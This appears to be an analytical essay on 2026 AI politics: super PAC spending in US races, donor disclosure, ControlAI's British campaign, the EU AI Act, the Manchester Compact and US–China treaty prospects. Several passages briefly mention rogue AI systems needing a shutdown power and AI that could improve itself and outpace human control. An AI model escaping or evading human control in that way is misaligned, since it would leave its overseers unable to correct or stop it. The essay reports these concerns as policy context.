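Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. It spent the most supporting Graham in South Carolina, a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", but Graham's defeat is weak evidence that the industry's support hurt her. A network of this kind sends money late to a safe state only when its candidate is already in trouble, so late spending should be associated with defeat even if the advertisements helped a little.

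Almost all the results for the nine Public First candidates Gage lists were predictable from party alone. Seven ran in contests between a Democrat and a Republican, and the Democrat won every time, whichever one Public First supported. The other two were Wiener, who beat a fellow Democrat in San Francisco, and Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, a Republican who beat an independent.

Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat, won one of those contests, in Florida. Leading the Future had spent over $300,000 on him in the primaries, while Public First supported his Republican opponent, Scott Singer. These choices were the reverse of what the networks' allies in Washington might suggest.

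Public First may have made more difference to Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat. It spent $1.6 million to help her against a progressive challenger in the March primary, and she won narrowly. She co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, so a small number of primary voters may have affected who leads the party on AI. But some progressives who should be Public First's allies on AI wanted her opponent to win.

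Every candidate the populist groups opposed lost. Tomorrow Together opposed six and Guardrails Alliance opposed five, for a total of ten people, because both groups opposed Jon Husted, the Republican senator whom Brown defeated in Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans, and several represented districts that Democrats would have tried to win in any year.

The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. A national swing towards Democrats does not explain his loss. Guardrails Alliance spent heavily against him and put $300,000 into supporting his opponent, Angela Gonzalez-Torres. Other groups and local issues may have mattered more, but Gomez is a better example than the nine Republicans for populists who want to show that industry support is dangerous to a politician.

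### Better evidence of influence

In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections, and their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. They found larger effects in primaries, where voters cannot rely on party labels. This supports the networks' decision to spend early. An AI super PAC could test its own advertisements by showing them in a random half of a district's neighbourhoods and comparing the results, though it might not publish the findings if the advertisements had little effect.

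Campaign money can also bring influence without changing votes. In another experiment by Kalla and Broockman, a political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with its members. The group told some offices, chosen at random, that the attendees were donors, and senior officials in those offices were more than three times as likely to meet them as in the other offices. A super PAC that supports a candidate who is sure to win may therefore gain access even if its spending has no effect on the election.

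Candidates supported by the Leading the Future network do not always agree with it. After Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Donalds, he came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the network's main beneficiaries in the House, wants federal guardrails and says AI could "destroy our kids". Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000 in support, is closer to the network's position. He stresses innovation and competitiveness, though he might have held that view without the network's support.

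The next Congress will provide a better test if it votes on preemption. Researchers could then compare the members each network supported with members of the same party, from similar districts, who had taken similar positions before 2026. A large difference in their votes would suggest that the money mattered. But a network might also have supported candidates because it knew about views that do not appear in their records. Public First told Transformer that two of its Texas candidates, who had said little about AI in public, held strong views in private.

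Campaign money may also affect what legislators leave out of bills. Because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, Leading the Future could weaken a bill without persuading a majority. If it can get a few senators to insist on weaker evaluations, it may get a good return on its $54 million, but counting election victories wouldn't capture that influence.

### Industry money on both sides

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats both large networks as parts of the same problem, even though Anthropic wants more regulation than Andreessen does. The centre, which campaigns for stricter election law, calculates that AI companies and a few of their leaders and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and secretive nonprofits before the midterms. It argues that a tiny group with an enormous financial interest in AI is deciding which policies politicians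 consider, while ordinary voters go unheard.

Public First is especially vulnerable to the complaint about secrecy because transparency is the first thing it demands of AI companies. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* examined its early filings and found that the nonprofit had passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs. Since Anthropic's gift could not be spent on elections, that money came from undisclosed donors.

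Leading the Future has named the people who fund its super PACs, but its nonprofit, Build American AI, does not have to name its funders. Leading the Future's spending is harder to follow. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's investigation, it routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group believes violates disclosure rules.

Public First declined to name its donors, as a matter of policy. Its spokesman told Transformer that the group was promoting the public's demand for safeguards in an election that "anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy". Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who openly gave $500,000 to its super PAC, said that using a nonprofit this way seemed "pretty standard" and that he wanted to counteract the industry's spending.

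This is a reasonable defence of raising the money. If Public First had refused to compete, Leading the Future might have become as frightening as Fairshake was in 2024, and politicians who agreed with most voters about AI would have had nobody to help them. It is a much weaker defence of hiding the donors, because Amodei, Cohen and the Anthropic researcher Jan Leike gave under their own names and the super PACs could still spend what they gave. Some employees may fear for their jobs if they donate against their employer's interests, but that would not justify hiding a wealthy investor, and the public can't tell which kind of donor gave the hidden money.

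Carson also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, which helped lead the November campaign to keep Democrats who take the industry's super PAC money from chairing committees that deal with AI. A member of Congress could fairly ask him whether help from Public First, backed by $40 million from Anthropic, would count as industry money.

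## Coalitions in Britain, the European Union and other countries

An outside campaign as expensive as the $8 million one against Alex Bores would be illegal in Britain. At the 2024 general election, a registered outside group could spend at most about £17,500 in any one constituency during the year before the vote, and British broadcasters may not carry paid political advertisements. France bans company donations to candidates. AI companies in these countries lobby mainly by talking to ministers and officials. Parties, unions and welfare systems also differ from those in the United States, so comparing countries helps show which features of the American contest are due to AI and which are particular to the United States.

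### AI and work in 33 parliaments

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, drawing on 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. Word lists in many languages picked out 19,411 speeches that might concern AI. A language model then found that 5,317 of these connected AI with work. It classified each by whether the speaker saw a threat to workers, an opportunity or both, and by what the speaker wanted done. The researchers withheld the speaker's party from the model. On 538 speeches that a person also coded, the model and the person agreed 97.8% of the time on whether a speech was about AI and work.

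Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55.2% were meant to enable AI, through measures such as investment, infrastructure and help for firms that adopt it. Regulation or restriction made up 21.8%, training 20.6%, and compensation, such as income support or shorter working hours, 2.3%.

| Party family | View of AI's effect on work | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | Threat, in about nine speeches in ten | Regulation and restriction |
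| Greens | Leans towards threat | Evenly split between regulation and enablement |
| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally | Enablement, with a large minority for regulation |
| Liberals, Christian democrats, conservatives | Opportunity, in 80–86% of speeches | Enablement |
| Radical right | Much the same as conservatives | Enablement |

Chueri and Törnberg conclude that parties disagree about whether to enable AI or regulate it, and hardly at all about how to compensate people who lose from it. They suggest that these people may not yet form a large enough group to organise around. Another possible reason is that many of these countries already have the benefits that American politicians are proposing. Danish unemployment insurance, for example, can last two years. The study's categories also matter a little, because it counts taxes meant to discourage automation as regulation,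 so Greg Casar's token tax might have counted as regulation even though it would fund jobs.

Radical-right politicians talk about AI much as conservatives do, in terms of competitiveness and the danger of falling behind. This is surprising because earlier research found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for the radical right. The study doesn't establish that Steve Bannon and Josh Hawley are peculiar to the United States, because it covers only lower houses. It leaves out Hawley, who is a senator, and Bannon, who holds no office, and the American speeches it does count lean strongly towards presenting AI as an opportunity. Europe may also have figures like Bannon outside parliament.

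The speeches also end three months before the Hugging Face break-in and are only about AI and work, so they give little evidence of which parties would support tests for dangerous models. Even in 2026, speeches about AI and work made up less than 1% of the total.

The researchers also found that governing parties are somewhat keener on AI than opposition parties, even after accounting for party family, country and year. Britain fits this pattern well. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. The party then won power but produced no bill, as LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained.

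### The British campaign for a ban

ControlAI, the group that wants Britain to prohibit superintelligence, has campaigned on that broken promise. It asks members of parliament to sign its four-sentence *Campaign Statement*, which ends by calling on Britain to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". The statement calls superintelligence a threat to national security but does not ask for a ban.

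ControlAI's team of about three full-time advisers started in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts. By May 2026 its campaign had 125 signatures, 93 from Westminster and the rest from the devolved legislatures, according to lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Nearly half of the politicians who met the advisers and did not already support the campaign went on to sign. The campaign gained about 70 Westminster signatures a year, compared with an average of about 45 for Zero Hour, a climate campaign with a similar method. However, Zero Hour asked politicians to support a particular bill, which is a bigger commitment. The comparison comes from members of a group that works with ControlAI, who disclose this link.

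lgonza also counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, against about one for ControlAI. This is where British companies' influence is likely to lie. A campaign can win over many backbenchers cheaply, but ministers control most of the parliamentary timetable.

ControlAI has wealthy backers, including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic. The group spends its money on briefings, and its supporters come from across the political spectrum. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* lists John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party,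 and Desmond Swayne, a Conservative, among the amendment's 11 backers. The government rejected the idea.

Sobel went further on 8 September with a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* explains that the bill defines superintelligence by its capability to damage national security by making the human authorities ineffective. Unlike the American computing thresholds, this definition won't become outdated when training gets cheaper, but it is hard to apply before a system exists. The bill therefore lets the government monitor and restrict "precursors" too, and most of the practical argument would be about what counts as one.

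More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government called it the wrong approach. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support and are usually meant to draw attention to an issue. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that this one would go no further than most. By November, Ben Lake of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru was preparing to lead the first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI, according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026).

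### Two committees and the unions

On 14 September parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for a broad AI bill. It wanted a single regulator that could test systems, require approval for high-risk uses and order a dangerous product off the market. Developers would have to submit powerful new models to the AI Security Institute, the government body that now tests them only with the companies' consent. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the committee would also ban some uses of AI, such as subliminal manipulation, and the development of superintelligence.

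In the United States, people who worry about biased software and people who worry about extinction usually write separate bills. The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights put both sets of demands in one report, as parts of a single argument about human rights. Alex Sobel, the MP who chaired the committee, also had a role in the shutdown amendment and the bill to ban superintelligence, so support for strict rules in parliament may be narrower than three separate initiatives would suggest. The government made no commitments by its deadline to answer the report, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

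A second committee, the Commons business committee, provides better evidence. In November it called for an AI Safety and Security Bill, with a regulator that could pause risky training, delay a release or suspend a service. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that the committee presented safeguards as good for growth. The committee estimated that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and hoped to make AI testing an export industry. Although its main concern is business, its position is close to the American safeguards coalition's.

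Unlike either committee, British unions mostly want workers to have more control over how AI is used at work, as American unions do. In 2024 the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the national federation, published a draft law that would make employers consult workers before using AI to make important decisions about them, and would let workers demand that a person review such a decision. In 2025 the TUC asked the government to attach conditions to public money for AI so that workers would share the gains. Several large British unions belong to the Labour Party and vote at its conference, a formal power that American unions lack in the Democratic Party, but they have not yet won an AI law.

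Chueri and Törnberg found that copyright and creative work made up 36.1% of what politicians said about regulating AI and work, nearly three times the share for software that manages or monitors workers. In 2025 Beeban Kidron, a film director and peer, led a long fight in the House of Lords to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they use. She has also signed ControlAI's statement. A British legislator can therefore connect the copyright campaign with the fear of superintelligence, and no super PAC has to choose between the two causes.

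### Who supported and resisted the European Union's rules

The European Union has imposed binding duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. The dispute over these duties divided governments more than parties. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, regulated particular uses of AI, such as hiring, and did not mention general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added duties for providers of these models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace those duties with codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties.

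France had Mistral to protect, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it. An association of small European technology firms, however, wanted model makers to have duties. If the company that trains a model has no obligations, a start-up that builds a product on it may have to answer for faults it cannot inspect. Small firms that buy models and small firms that train them can therefore want opposite things, although American accelerationists usually speak for "Little Tech" as if small firms had one interest.

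Under the compromise, every developer must still document its models and have a copyright policy. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations must also assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The European Parliament passed the act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. Two weeks earlier, Mistral had announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed politicians who had thought they were defending European independence.

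A code of practice explains how to comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, and the European Commission published the code in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Signing is voluntary, but Meta must still show in some other way that it complies with the act.

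These are nearly the same positions the companies later took on pacing. Meta differed from the other companies both times, and Musk supported safety rules but resisted other rules. The companies' views seem to differ much less across the Atlantic than the parties' views do.

The 2026 postponement concerned a different part of the act. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, wanted to pause the rules for high-risk uses, and France and Germany supported a delay. American officials and technology companies also pressed for looser rules. The Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. More than 100 civil society groups and unions objected to the Commission's wider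 package of changes. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028.

The duties for the most powerful models stayed in force, so the people most worried about catastrophe lost little from the delay. European job applicants, workers and borrowers, whom the AI ethics camp wants to protect, lost the most. The American grand bargain would have divided the two camps in the same way.

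### The Manchester Compact

Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, wants other countries to agree before Britain goes much further alone. By September he was promising to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a "tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. He cited a letter from the AI Security Institute, which believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

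The agreement he proposes is the Manchester Compact. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four "guardrails":

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham hopes leaders will sign it at a summit in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. That is a long wait given how close he believes the danger is, and he admits work has to start sooner. The institute is to publish proposed standards first. Its budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), so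 Britain has expertise to offer.

General principles should be easy to agree on. Telegraph India's *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse* reports that in November 2025 India's prime minister called for a global compact that included human oversight and transparency. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) examined 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no talk of an AI race or of rivalry in their discussions of AI governance. Turobov takes this as evidence that cooperation can survive bad relations between countries, but it can also mean that the documents required very little of countries. The G20's 2019 AI principles are not binding, and they did not stop anyone from racing.

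### China's reply to pacing

China's government responded to Amodei's September essay by warning against fearmongering, and it made no offer. The foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said such talk would "only disrupt the process of global AI governance", according to Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026). The state newspaper Global Times was harsher, charging that the plan was meant to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", according to Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge.

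The complaint has some basis in the plan, because Amodei wants China to accept limits on AI while the United States keeps denying it advanced chips. From Beijing, that looks like a proposal to make the American lead permanent. Amodei would answer that the lead gives China a reason to negotiate. Both views could be right. In that case, the United States would have to offer China access to chips to get an agreement, and its refusal to supply them is the main obstacle to one.

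Guo rejected the essay's approach but not international rules. President Xi Jinping has said that AI must "always remain under human control", and Burnham wants the G20 to declare this in almost the same words. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had to give up much at home to make that promise, because no company or ministry had been asking to automate a nuclear launch. They would have to give up much more to accept a limit on training.

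### Why a treaty needs supporters in each country

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a game played at two tables, because a negotiator has to reach a deal with other governments that people at home will also accept. Suppose the United States and China are negotiating how long companies must wait before using a new model to build its successor. The US Senate would accept up to 45 days if inspectors could enter Chinese data centres. China would accept up to 60 days and the inspectors, but only if the United States sold it more chips. The negotiators could easily agree on 30 days, but 34 senators who opposed the chip sales could still block the treaty, because ratification requires two-thirds of the Senate.

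In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or leave developing countries without commitments. Bill Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol anyway but never sent it to the Senate for approval. A president can also make an agreement without the Senate's approval, but the next president can abandon it, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. For now the obstacle is the president, who has rejected pacing.

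China's leaders do not need votes, but they also have people to satisfy. Chip makers and AI companies want to grow, and an agreement would require security officials to let foreigners into sensitive buildings. Limits also have supporters. Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, co-wrote the 2024 article in which Bengio and Hinton asked governments to be ready to license powerful models. Such scientists may do more to bring about an agreement than anything Amodei writes, because officials in Beijing cannot dismiss them as American competitors.

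ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, says that a national law cannot stop someone from developing superintelligence in another country, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*. The group therefore also advised on Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence, and both bills would require governments to seek a treaty. It has also started briefing legislators in Canada and Germany. This work is at an early stage, and ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Germany still names Canada instead of Germany as the country that should negotiate the agreement.

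Domestic support also matters after the signing, because companies must obey national laws but not communiqués. The European Commission can already demand access to a powerful model to evaluate it, but Britain's institute depends on the companies' consent. In November Burnham promised a law on cybersecurity but none on frontier models. The business committee warned him that seeking an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home. Even if every G20 leader signed the Manchester Compact as it stands, Britain would still have no legal power to make a developer open its models to the independent experts the compact calls for.
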